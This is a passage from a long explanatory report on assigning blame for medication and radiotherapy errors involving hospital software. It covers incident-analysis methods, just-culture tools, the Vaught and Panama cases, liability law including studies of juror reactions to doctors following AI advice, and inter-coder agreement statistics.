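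CAST has practical limits. Wong and Pawlicki summarize an analysis of a radiotherapy incident that was meant to cover the therapists, the treatment planner, the department manager and the device manufacturers, but the entries on the manufacturers' beliefs and circumstances read "Not described". Clinicians also find the control diagrams hard to draw. Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, says that shortages of time and knowledge limit CAST's use in health care. AcciMap seems easier to learn but is also slow, and only four of the 300 Australian investigations used it.

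The evidence that these methods work better is limited. *A Systems Approach to Analyzing and Preventing Hospital Adverse Events*, by Samost, Dekker and colleagues, presents CAST as a more powerful alternative to the thinking behind root cause analysis, but Leveson co-wrote it. Wong and Pawlicki cite several comparisons in which CAST found more causal factors. A longer list may include causes that other methods missed, but it may also divide the same causes more finely, as in the third row of the shares table.

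Wong and Pawlicki also applied CAST, AcciMap and two chain-of-events methods to one incident, in which a patient with rectal cancer received radiation 10 cm from the intended place. Using root cause analysis, they traced the error to a wrong entry in the records and a busy schedule. In their AcciMap analysis, they added that the department had allowed a way of positioning patients without providing enough support to do it safely. Their CAST analysis highlighted an ambulance crew that had brought in another urgent patient without coordinating with the treatment staff. They made up plausible details to illustrate each method, so the exercise shows what each emphasizes but not which is most accurate. They say that a fair test would need several trained teams with the same time and access to the facts.

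Until someone runs that test, a hospital is probably better off improving its root cause analyses than replacing them. It can add CAST's questions about what each person knew and believed, then use AcciMap's levels to check whether the investigation looked for causes outside the hospital.

### When somebody has to divide the bill

Courts and insurers cannot always avoid shares. If a patient wins $1.2 million from a hospital and a pump maker, somebody has to decide who pays what. Refusing to divide the sum does not make the outcome neutral. Chockler and Halpern point to the American doctrine of joint and several liability, under which an injured person can recover the full amount from whichever wrongdoer can afford it. Without some way to divide the cost afterwards, a hospital could pay for a pump maker's bad design simply because it was easier to sue, and the pump maker would have less reason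 to improve the design. A rough share can be fairer than none. (How the law compares the fault of the parties is a separate matter.)

If shares are unavoidable, it helps to divide the cost among those who might pay rather than among causes. The hospital employs the two nurses and prints the label, so it counts once, however many mistakes its staff made. The pump maker also counts once, however many faults its pump had. Neither side can then gain by splitting the other's errors. The count is still partly arbitrary, because there would be three parties if an outside company ran the pharmacy. An expert who proposes a figure should therefore list the factors, state the rule for dividing the cost, and show how the result changes under other reasonable groupings. In the fluorouracil example, it is more honest to give a range of a quarter to a half, depending on how we count, than to give 33%.

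A percentage has a firmer basis when the uncertainty is about whether an error caused the harm at all. Suppose 20% of certain patients bleed on the correct dose of heparin and 30% bleed on a higher one, and the higher dose never prevents a bleed. Then 20 of every 30 patients who bleed on the higher dose would have bled anyway, so the chance that the error caused any one patient's bleed is one third. Chockler and Halpern apply the same reasoning to a farmer whose spraying raises a neighbor's risk of a cold from 20% to 30%, and arrive at damages of $100 for a cold that costs the neighbor $300. Better data could show that the true chance is higher or lower, but no data can show whether two nurses count as one factor or two.

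## Deciding whether an individual should be held to account

Even when an overdose has been fully explained, hospital managers must still decide whether the nurse who set the pump goes back to work, retrains or faces discipline. A licensing board, a prosecutor or a jury may later judge the same facts differently. Many health services now make this decision under a just culture, a policy of responding to honest error with support and redesign, and reserving sanctions for reckless or deliberate acts.

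### Five questions for managers

Hospitals in England use NHS England's *Being fair tool*, published in May 2025. Managers may use it only after a systems-based investigation has raised concerns about someone's conduct. A member of the patient-safety team and a member of the workforce team must use it together. If they suspect that a crime contributed to a death or a life-changing injury, they refer the case to the police.

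Investigators first apply the substitution test by asking whether colleagues would have acted the same way. If so, the inquiry into the individual normally ends and the systems investigation continues. If not, or if nobody knows, investigators ask whether the person received the same training as colleagues, whether they themselves have allowed for the person's background, and whether supervision was adequate. They refer any gap to the person's supervisor or education lead.

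Next they ask whether an agreed protocol or accepted practice covered the action, and whether it was workable and matched what staff really did. Again, a "no" normally ends the inquiry into the individual.

Managers only then consider whether anything suggests recklessness, willful neglect or an intention to cause harm. If so, the hospital may contact the professional regulator or the police. If not, managers ask about drugs, alcohol and illness, which they handle under the hospital's health policies. Finally, they ask about mitigating circumstances. If there are none, the clinician may face extra training, supervision or discipline.

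The 2018 version, which EPUT's *A just culture guide* reproduces, started instead with whether the person intended harm, and it included a question about whether they had knowingly departed from protocol. The new order should screen out most honest mistakes before anyone discusses motive. The last question in Reason's original decision tree was whether the person had a history of unsafe acts. NHS England now leaves this out, which is sensible because a nurse who programs 40 infusions a week will make more mistakes than an equally careful colleague who programs five.

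### When everyone uses the override

Software matters most to the question about workable rules. Suppose a hospital's policy reserves the drug cabinet's override for emergencies, but the cabinet's log shows that 45 of a ward's 50 nurses used it for routine drugs last month. A nurse who did so broke the policy but followed the ward's accepted practice. The answer would be different if only one nurse had done it. Investigators should count how many nurses use the override this way before they interview managers, who may know only the written policy.

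A log of dismissed warnings can make an ordinary act look defiant. A nurse who reads a warning and decides to ignore it leaves the same entry as one who clicks away the thirtieth warning of the shift without taking it in. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk, so the entry alone can't establish it.

A workaround that everyone uses may still be dangerous. Its wide use is as much a reason for the hospital to fix whatever makes the proper procedure so slow as it is a reason to excuse the individual.

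### The case against flowcharts

Critics argue that any such procedure still steers managers towards individuals, because it starts from one person's action and managers have already singled somebody out by the time they open it. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that no clear line separates honest error from recklessness, so what matters is who draws one. In a hospital, the employer usually draws it, having also chosen the software and set the staffing levels, and may be facing a lawsuit. People also draw the line in different places, as Lorenzo and colleagues found in their Spanish film experiment.

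The design of the NHS tool gives the critics some support. None of its outcomes refers the case to the software's maker. A nurse who was neither reckless nor ill can still face discipline if there are no mitigating circumstances, although a just culture is supposed to reserve sanctions for worse conduct.

NHS England has tried to meet the objection by ruling out routine use of the procedure and by asking managers to consider first who is hurt and what they need, questions it takes from Dekker. The procedure is probably still better than none, because managers will make these decisions anyway and written questions at least give a nurse something to appeal against.

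### A paralytic instead of a sedative

On December 26, 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient with a brain bleed, was waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered 2 mg of the sedative Versed. The pharmacy verified the order at 2:49 p.m., according to CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), an inspection report from the federal agency that runs Medicare. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who was helping colleagues and training a newcomer, went to the drug cabinet.

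Vaught could not find Versed under the patient's name, so she chose the override, typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list. This was vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those that control breathing. The cabinet searched by generic name, and Versed's is midazolam. The override screen displayed a red warning that overrides were for urgent orders.

The log shows that Vaught removed the vial at 2:59. In interview extracts published by ZDoggMD, a medical commentary site, she said she had read the mixing instructions on the back but had not rechecked the name. She injected the drug and left. Technologists could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was too poor to show whether she was breathing. Staff called the emergency team at 3:29, and Murphey died early the next morning. Vaught had told the doctors about her mistake as soon as a colleague identified the vial.

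Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught within days. It did not report the error to the state health department as the law required, and the public learned of it only when CMS inspected the hospital in the fall of 2018. The inspectors found that the hospital had not thoroughly analyzed the event or all its causes, and that its policies gave no guidance on how to monitor patients after giving them high-risk drugs. An official told them that staff had checked the cabinet for faults, then talked about the basic steps the nurse had missed. The cabinet had worked as designed, so this check could not reveal the problem with the search. CMS threatened to end the hospital's Medicare agreement (Becker's Hospital Review, *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error*) but accepted the hospital's plan of correction.

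The 2018 NHS guide told managers to judge each action separately, and in this case the judgements differ.

| What Vaught did | What the hospital contributed | What other staff did or might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Used the override for a non-urgent drug | The cabinet allowed overrides for a paralytic | Vaught later testified that overrides were routine |
| Took the first drug under "VE" | The search used generic names | Nobody tested this |
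| Did not read the name on the vial | Radiology did not yet have barcode scanning | Unknown, but the red top carried a warning |
| Left without monitoring the patient | Policies did not say how to monitor | Radiology's own nurses had declined to give the sedative because the patient would need monitoring |

The hospital's fixes suggest how much the design mattered. In March 2018 it took vecuronium off the override list but kept another paralytic, rocuronium, for emergencies. That November it changed the search so that staff had to type "PARA" to find any paralytic. After that, a nurse who typed "VE" on the override screen could no longer get vecuronium.

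### Prosecuting the nurse

Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult in February 2019, but did not charge the hospital. Their case rested less on her choice of drug than on what she missed afterwards. Versed is a liquid, whereas vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed, and the top of its vial warned of a paralyzing agent. Reading the label would have taken seconds and saved Murphey's life. The prosecutors compared Vaught to someone driving with their eyes closed. On this view, anyone permitted to handle lethal drugs has a duty to look at them, and a badly designed cabinet does not excuse failing to do so.

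In March 2022 the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and of the abuse charge. Under Tennessee law, a reckless person is aware of a grave risk and disregards it, while a criminally negligent person ought to be aware of it but is not. The jury therefore convicted her of homicide for failing to notice a risk, which a just culture would normally handle without sanctions. She faced up to eight years in prison, but Judge Jennifer Smith gave her three years' probation, with the conviction to be expunged if she completed it, and called the error "a terrible, terrible mistake", according to Daily Nurse.

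The Institute for Safe Medication Practices and the American Nurses Association objected strongly. They argued mainly that hospitals learn about dangerous designs because staff admit mistakes. Vaught admitted hers immediately, and her own statements helped to convict her, so the next nurse has a reason to stay quiet. The threat of prison also cannot deter people from mistakes they don't know they are making. The nurses' association, quoted by MedicalBrief, added that short staffing and constant patient turnover make tragic mistakes more likely. Safety literature that the federal inspectors cited had already warned that the most common error with paralytics seemed to be giving one in place of another drug.

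The prosecution's best evidence is the powder, because mixing it should have made Vaught doubt she was holding Versed. But the prosecution's list of missed warnings may make her conduct look worse than it was. Someone who sincerely believes she has the right vial can miss several warnings because of that one belief, without deciding separately to ignore each one. The objectors' prediction that staff will report fewer errors is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can count unreported errors.

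In 2024 Kentucky gave health workers immunity from criminal liability for errors in care, except in cases such as gross negligence or intentional misconduct. In March 2025 the Tennessee Court of Appeals refused to restore RaDonda Vaught's nursing license (Becker's Hospital Review, *Tennessee court denies RaDonda Vaught's bid to reinstate nursing license*). By June 2026 she was using her error to warn others (Farmer, 2026, *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary tale*).

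### Twice the radiation in Panama

Unlike Vaught, who bypassed a safeguard, physicists at Panama's national cancer institute entered data in a way that the software accepted but calculated wrongly. The institute shaped its radiation beams with metal blocks that protected healthy tissue, and its planning software, made by the American company Multidata, allowed up to four blocks per beam. In August 2000 a doctor wanted five, and the physicists found that they could trace all the blocks as if they were one.

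*Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), by a team that the International Atomic Energy Agency sent to the hospital, reports that the software calculated the correct treatment time if a physicist traced the inner and outer edges of the blocks in opposite directions. If the physicist traced both in the same direction, the software roughly doubled the time. It gave no warning, and the diagram on the screen looked the same as it did for correctly entered data.

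The hospital treated 28 patients under the changed method. Doctors noticed unusually prolonged diarrhea in November 2000 and asked the physicists to review the plans. The physicists checked the charts and found no errors, because they assumed the computer's treatment times were right. They discovered the mistake in March 2001. By the time the IAEA team arrived in late May, eight patients had died, at least five of them probably from radiation.

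A manual calculation, or a test in a tank of water, would have exposed the error before the first treatment. The physicists did neither, which is the best argument for holding them responsible. But the department had no written procedure for planning treatments and no routine check of the computer's results. The IAEA team also doubted that the software's instructions were clear enough. Under the NHS questions, the lack of a working protocol would probably have ended the inquiry into the physicists, unless managers thought the physicists had been reckless.

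The IAEA report expressly leaves questions of responsibility aside. In 2004 a Panamanian court convicted two of the physicists of involuntary manslaughter. As in Nashville, only people who had used the software were convicted. Multidata said the hospital should have checked the results. In 2003 the company accepted an American court order, sought by the FDA, that barred it from making and selling its radiotherapy devices until it met the agency's quality rules.

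### Who pays the patient

A civil court can decide who should compensate the patient even if no one deserves punishment. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for negligence must show that the clinician owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. American juries choose between experts hired by the two sides, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts. Hospitals generally have to pay for their employees' negligence.

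A patient can also sue the maker under product liability, by showing that a defect in the design, manufacture or warnings caused the injury. In principle the patient does not have to prove that the maker was careless, although American courts often judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative existed. They have also disagreed about whether software sold on its own is a product, though there is less doubt about software built into a pump.

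If several parties were at fault, most American states have the jury assign each a percentage of the blame. Jurors typically weigh how badly each party behaved and how closely that conduct was connected to the injury. Suppose they award $1.2 million and put 60% of the fault on the hospital and 40% on the software vendor. If each pays only its own share, the hospital owes $720,000 and the vendor $480,000.

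The contract between a hospital and a software vendor can change who pays, so payment is poor evidence of fault. Ross Koppel and David Kreda reported in *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (2009) that vendors' contracts often made hospitals responsible for harm involving the software, even when the vendor knew about the defect. The vendors reasoned that clinicians are trained professionals who should catch the software's mistakes. With such a clause, the hospital in the example could owe the full $1.2 million even though the jury put 40% of the fault on the vendor.

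Koppel and Kreda also objected to clauses that stopped hospitals from telling each other about faults. US rules adopted in 2020 largely forbid such clauses for federally certified health records software, but do not ban clauses that shift the cost.

### The EU's new rules for software

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, whether it runs in a pump, on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. It covers AI systems but not free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Pumps already on the market by then generally stay under the 1985 directive.

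A maker remains liable to a patient who received the wrong dose if the cause was a defect it introduced in a later update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely.

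Under the most important provision for apportioning blame, other people's mistakes do not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes. If a defective pump and a nurse's error together harm a patient, only the patient's own fault can reduce what the pump's maker owes the patient. The maker may still try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

The maker cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract. But the directive does not generally forbid a hospital from agreeing to reimburse the maker afterwards, so the kind of clause that Koppel and Kreda criticized may survive in another form. A hospital that substantially modifies a product can also count as its manufacturer. Courts will have to decide whether changing dose limits or default units is ever a substantial modification.

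### How jurors judge a doctor who rejects AI advice

Real verdicts on AI advice are scarce, so researchers have given invented cases to members of the public. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults and analyzed responses from the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system on her chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

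Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The table shows the average ratings, where a higher number means less blame.

| AI advice | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
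| Unusual | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI system had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not. The dose and the harm were the same in both cases, so the 1.22-point difference came from the advice alone. By 2023 the gap among Americans had shrunk to 0.42, but the two surveys used different panels, so this may not reflect a real change in attitudes.

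Both teams conclude that accepting advice to give standard care protects a doctor, while rejecting unusual advice offers no clear protection. Hindsight may partly explain this. Because the patient always came to harm, a doctor who rejected the advice appeared to have turned down the dose that would have worked. The participants also read on their own from short summaries, without the expert witnesses and deliberation of a real trial.

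Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study with similar findings, in which participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The researchers varied whether AI was involved, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rate. Participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had missed the abnormality too, and knowing the AI's error rate also reduced blame.

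A follow-up tested whether the order of work affects blame. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI result. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand, although the patient suffered the same brain damage. A hospital that expects its staff to disagree with software therefore has a legal reason to record their conclusions before they see its answer, but the extra reading takes time that a busy department may not have.

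## Coding many incidents and checking that coders agree

Managers and juries judge one case at a time, but a hospital choosing between a new ordering screen and more training needs to know what goes wrong most often, so reviewers read hundreds of incident reports and code each one by cause. People have used counts from the same 2,522 American reports to claim both that ordering software contributed to 7% of ordering errors and that it was involved in 52%. Before relying on either figure, it helps to know what the coders counted and whether other coders would have sorted the reports the same way.

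### Human, technical or both

Many investigators use a classification by Farah Magrabi and colleagues, who reviewed 42,616 incident reports from one Australian state, found 99 that involved computers, and built categories from what staff had described. They later added categories from American reports and tested the classification on reports from England. In 2019 the International Organization for Standardization based a specification for reporting safety problems with health software on it. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Classification tool for health service organisations* (2020) sets out 24 categories in four groups.

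| Group | Number of categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Availability and infrastructure | 9 | Slow network; power failure; a user who cannot log in |
| Using the system | 5 | Wrong entry or retrieval; gaps in training; interruptions |
| Problems with the system | 6 | Wrong output; a confusing drop-down list; poor local configuration; a faulty link to a smart pump |
| Transitions | 4 | Records split between paper and computer; software updates |

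The coder first checks that software was involved, then reads the description and assigns one or more categories. Researchers usually separate problems with use from problems with the machine, and divide machine problems into hardware and software. They also record the consequence for the patient.

In the case of the boy who received 38½ antibiotic tablets, the doctor entered 160 in a mg/kg field, which is a wrong entry. The hospital had chosen that default unit, which is a local configuration problem. With both codes, the incident counts as human and technical. If the hospital allows only one code per incident, the statistics may list this one as a typing error.

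Jabin and Hammar (2022), in *Issues with the Swedish e-prescribing system*, coded 24 incidents this way. In one, 30 prescriptions failed to pass from one system to another. A warning appeared, but staff misread it for 17 of the prescriptions. The researchers coded a faulty link between the systems, a missing output, and staff failing to retrieve the information. The 24 incidents produced 47 codes, five of them for human problems. Human problems made up 11% of the codes but occurred in 21% of the incidents, so a report that gives only one of these figures should specify which.

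### Agreement beyond chance

If two people read the same incident reports and decide whether software was the cause of each incident, the simplest check is how often they agree. They will sometimes agree by chance, especially when most incidents belong in one category, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

| | Coder B: software | Coder B: not software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: software | 20 | 10 | 30 |
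| Coder A: not software | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 incidents. If each had instead picked 30 incidents at random, both would have chosen "software" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and "not software" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). They would have agreed on 58% without reading a word. Kappa is the improvement they made on chance, divided by the greatest improvement they could have made:

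(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when a cause is rare. If each coder had chosen "software" for only ten incidents and they had still agreed on 80, all 80 would have been incidents that neither coder attributed to software. Chance alone would have produced 82% agreement, so kappa would have been −0.11.

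The gap between percent agreement and kappa also appears in real reviews. In *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, Dutch reviewers agreed 82% to 86% of the time on whether a preventable adverse event had occurred, but kappa was only 0.58.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, but the same value can get different labels. *Prescribing errors in children* (Satir, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2023) describes a kappa of 0.476 as moderate agreement. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, a paper on errors in surgery, uses a scale on which the same value is weak. Asking for the number and the table it was calculated from is safer than relying on the label.

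### How well coders agree in practice

Satir and colleagues had two experienced pharmacists review the records of a sample of children in a Zurich hospital. The pharmacists used the same manual but often disagreed about whether a prescription contained an error, and they agreed only slightly more than expected by chance on how much harm an error could have done.

Coders usually agree more about causes. *Causes and types of voluntarily reported unintentional medication discrepancies in care transitions* (Limmen, van Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026) used PRISMA-Medical, a root cause analysis method that sorts causes into technical, organizational, human and other. Two junior researchers coded 992 Dutch reports of medication lists that had gone wrong when patients moved between care settings, and agreed on 73.5%. *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden*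 (Jabin, Steen and colleagues, 2023) applied Magrabi's classification to 37 incidents, and *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) coded 1,315 errors at an Australian children's hospital. The table also includes pharmacists' coding of reports to MEDMARX, an American database of medication errors.

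| Coding | What the coders decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Jabin and colleagues | Human or technical factors | 0.86 and 0.85 |
| Raban and colleagues | How the software contributed | 0.80 |
| Raban and colleagues | Whether the error was technology-related | 0.79 |
| Limmen and colleagues | Cause | 0.62 |
| MEDMARX reports | Why the error occurred | 0.58 |
| Satir and colleagues | Whether there was an error | 0.48 |
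| Satir and colleagues | Severity of potential harm | 0.16 |

These figures suggest that two trained people can agree fairly well on whether software played a part if they have a clear definition and enough information. The figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because the coders had different evidence and different numbers of categories to choose from.

Two coders who carefully follow the same rule will get a high kappa even if the rule gives the wrong answer. Limmen and colleagues attributed 94% of their incidents to human factors and 2% to technical ones. When someone ticked the wrong box in the electronic record and so entered the wrong time for a dose, the coders counted the error as human. Raban and colleagues would probably have considered the layout of the boxes and called the same slip a selection error, which their scheme classes as technology-related.

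The kappa of 0.62 also does not show whether the Dutch coders agreed on the split between people and technology. It must refer to the detailed categories, such as "verification" and "coordination", because with 94% of incidents in one main category, chance would produce about 89% agreement. Limmen and colleagues note that other studies of medication errors attributed 82% to 97% of incidents to organizational factors. They think the difference arose partly from the settings and kinds of error studied, and partly from how the causes were classified.

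### The same incidents before and after an investigation

In Sweden, when a clinician reports a problem with health software, the manufacturer has to investigate. This allowed Jabin and colleagues to code each incident twice, first from the clinician's report and then from the manufacturer's findings. Two coders worked independently each time and agreed closely.

Of the 32 incidents that could be coded as human or technical at both stages, 15 changed category. Eight went from technical to human. All seven that had started as human changed, six to technical and one to both. The paper's abstract says that over two-thirds of the incidents changed, but its table shows just under half.

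If the initial and final codes are treated as the work of two coders, kappa is about −0.22, which means they matched less often than chance would predict. The people who assigned the initial codes had agreed with each other almost every time, but they were reading the same incomplete reports.

The sample is small and includes only incidents that manufacturers had fully investigated, and these may have been unusually complicated. Manufacturers also have a reason to blame the user, so the later code is not necessarily correct, though six of the changes went against the manufacturers' interest. A hospital that codes incidents from the first report should mark the codes as provisional and recode at least a sample once it knows more.

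### 35,322 orders at a children's hospital

Raban and colleagues used pharmacists' reviews of drug orders rather than relying on reports. After the hospital introduced electronic ordering in 2016, pharmacists reviewed every drug order for selected admissions on nine wards in the first 70 days, a year later and four years later. They checked 35,322 orders and found 1,315 errors that could have caused moderate or worse harm.

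Two other reviewers, also clinical pharmacists, then decided independently whether each error was technology-related, meaning that the software's design or functions had very probably contributed. They could see the patient's record and re-enter the order in a test copy of the system. If a doctor had ordered a drug twice, for example, the reviewers could check whether the screen would have shown the first order. They classified 428 errors, or 32.5%, as technology-related.

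The most common mechanism was a way of working that paper had not required. Doctors often ordered a drug without looking at an up-to-date list of what the patient was already taking, particularly when they used an order set (a prepared group of orders), which limited their view of the list. If two doctors had the same chart open, one could also miss a drug that the other had just added. Magrabi's classification has a code for failing to retrieve information, and a coder could reasonably have used that code to classify some of these errors as human. The 32.5% is therefore the share of errors to which software contributed, and doctors may also have made mistakes in those cases.

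The technology-related share was higher for more dangerous errors. The figures below add up the three periods.

| Potential harm | Errors | Technology-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1,130 | 309 | 27% |
| Major | 164 | 102 | 62% |
| Serious (could cause death) | 21 | 17 | 81% |

The share for serious errors is uncertain because there were only 21 (95% confidence interval about 58% to 95%). The ratings describe potential harm, which the Zurich pharmacists could hardly agree on. Even so, random disagreement about severity would tend to weaken a pattern like this rather than create one. The software may make serious errors easier, perhaps because one wrong click can change a whole order. Or it may prevent many of the serious errors that doctors used to make on paper, so that most of the remaining ones are errors it contributes to. The study covers only errors made after the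 software arrived, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Technology-related errors fell from 1.47 per 100 orders at the start to 0.87 after a year, then rose to 1.11 after four years, which was not significantly different from the starting rate. But their share of all errors rose from 31% at the start to 43% after four years, because other errors fell by more than half, from about 3.2 to 1.5 per 100 orders. A manager who saw only the shares could wrongly conclude that the software had become more dangerous.

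The pharmacists also entered all 428 orders into the version of the system in use five years after its introduction. Its decision support would have guarded against 140 of them if doctors had used it as intended, but only ten orders triggered a hard stop.

### Why staff reports give different answers

Most hospitals don't have enough pharmacists to review 35,322 orders, so they count the incidents that staff report. For *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?* (2011), Redwood, Rajakumar and colleagues read all 485 medication incident reports that staff at an English hospital made over five months. They linked 73 of the incidents, or 15%, to the electronic prescribing system, because those incidents would not have happened without it.

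This is a but-for test, which is stricter than asking whether the software contributed. The 485 also included 158 reports about drug stock and supply, which a review of prescriptions would not detect. Without them, the share is 22%.

The count also depends on which errors staff notice. Almost half of the 73 incidents involved a missing electronic signature for a dose, which the next shift usually spotted. Some nurses said they had signed but the system had not registered it. In some cases a colleague saw the gap, assumed nobody had given the dose, and gave it again. A gap on the screen is easier to see and report than a wrong dose selected from a drop-down menu, which looks like any other order.

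The 7% and 52% come from *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (2017), a review of 2,522 reports of ordering errors from six American sites. Two pharmacists found that the software had actively contributed to 171 of the errors and judged that better software might have prevented another 1,137. The 52% combines both groups, so most of it is errors that the software failed to stop. The pharmacists could assign a cause to only 403 of these 1,308 incidents, because many reports contained too little detail.

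MEDMARX has the same weakness on a larger scale. From 2003 to 2010 it received 1.04 million reports, and the people filing them marked order entry as a contributing cause in 63,040. Pharmacists later read about 10,000 of these and could work out what the software had done in only half of them.

Lawes and Grissinger (2017), in *Medication Errors Attributed to Health Information Technology*, counted 889 Pennsylvania reports from the first half of 2016 that listed health software as a factor. Order entry was involved in 448, the pharmacy system in 251 and the electronic administration record in 250. These counts add up to more than 889, so some reports named more than one system. Grissinger told Government Technology that the findings were "absolutely not" a sign that patients had become less safe, and that many errors go unreported.

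| Errors in the total | What counted as linked to software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that pharmacists found in orders, with moderate or worse potential harm (Raban and colleagues) | Design or functions very probably contributed | 428 of 1,315 (33%) |
| Staff reports about any stage of medication (Redwood and colleagues) | Would not have happened without the system | 73 of 485 (15%) |
| Reports to MEDMARX | The person reporting ticked order entry | 63,040 of 1.04 million (6%) |
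| Reports of ordering errors at six American sites | Software actively contributed | 171 of 2,522 (7%) |
| The same reports | Software contributed or might have prevented the error | 1,308 of 2,522 (52%) |
| Pennsylvania reports (Lawes and Grissinger) | The report listed health software as a factor | 889, with no total for comparison |

None of these results shows that one hospital's software is safer than another's. Raban and colleagues cite a review of 14 studies in which the median technology-related share of prescribing errors was 26% and the highest was 77%. A hospital that wants to track its own software would probably do best to measure technology-related errors per 100 orders, using a regular sample that pharmacists review with the same definition each time. This takes more work than counting reports, but the rate does not rise just because staff have become more willing to report.

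### Clinicians and software specialists

In most of these studies the coders had similar training. Raban and colleagues' kappa of 0.79 measures agreement between two pharmacists, and a pharmacist and a software engineer might agree less.

In *Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors*, Ndabu, Mulgund and colleagues (2021) asked six IT experts and five clinicians to explain 12 errors taken from published studies. The IT experts mostly attributed the errors to technology, such as software development, data and the user interface. The clinicians more often cited people, processes and context, including how many patients a doctor had to see and how the hospital had introduced the software.

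Each group tended to find causes in the field it knew best, which looks more like expertise than self-protection. They also proposed different remedies. To stop doctors from writing in the wrong patient's chart, the IT experts would have allowed only one open chart at a time. The clinicians wanted to keep several open because they moved between patients, and asked instead how easily a doctor could notice the mistake. But the IT experts also often said that the doctor should double-check, even when they found a cause in the software.

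The researchers rightly call this a pilot study, since it had 11 participants, most of them trained or working around one university in the northeastern United States. They did not report how much the members of each group agreed with one another, so some of the contrast between the groups may come from individual differences. Their table of codes also supports the conclusion less clearly than their summary does. For the wrong-chart error, the table lists the clinical application among the causes the clinicians named but not among those the IT experts named. Both groups blamed a nurse's failure to change a default dose on the interface and the staff.

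The finding is still worth acting on because the remedy takes little effort. One coder can come from the wards and the other from the software team. If they disagree about an incident, each can write down what evidence would settle it, such as what the ordering screen showed, before they agree on a code.

### What the databases leave out

*Computerized Prescriber Order Entry Medication Safety (CPOEMS)*, a study for the FDA by Schiff, Wright and colleagues, examined ten ordering systems at six American health care organizations. The researchers found that error reports varied in quality and were often poor, that nobody collected them centrally, and that hospitals had no standard way to classify them. Vendors' restrictions on sharing screenshots also made it harder for hospitals to learn from each other. The researchers also had to use other sources, including pharmacists' records of orders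 they had questioned and orders that doctors had cancelled as mistakes.

American law adds another gap. Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed most ordinary electronic record software from the legal definition of a device, along with some decision support whose basis a clinician can check independently. The vendor of an ordering screen therefore generally does not have to report a malfunction that could kill someone, though a pump maker does, so finding no reports about an ordering program in the FDA's database is very weak evidence that the program is safe.

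Even for devices, the labels are unreliable. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports, 231 of them labeled as malfunctions. Many of the descriptions pointed to user error instead, such as inserting an expired cartridge of test strips. Anyone who counted only the labels would have attributed these incidents to the device.

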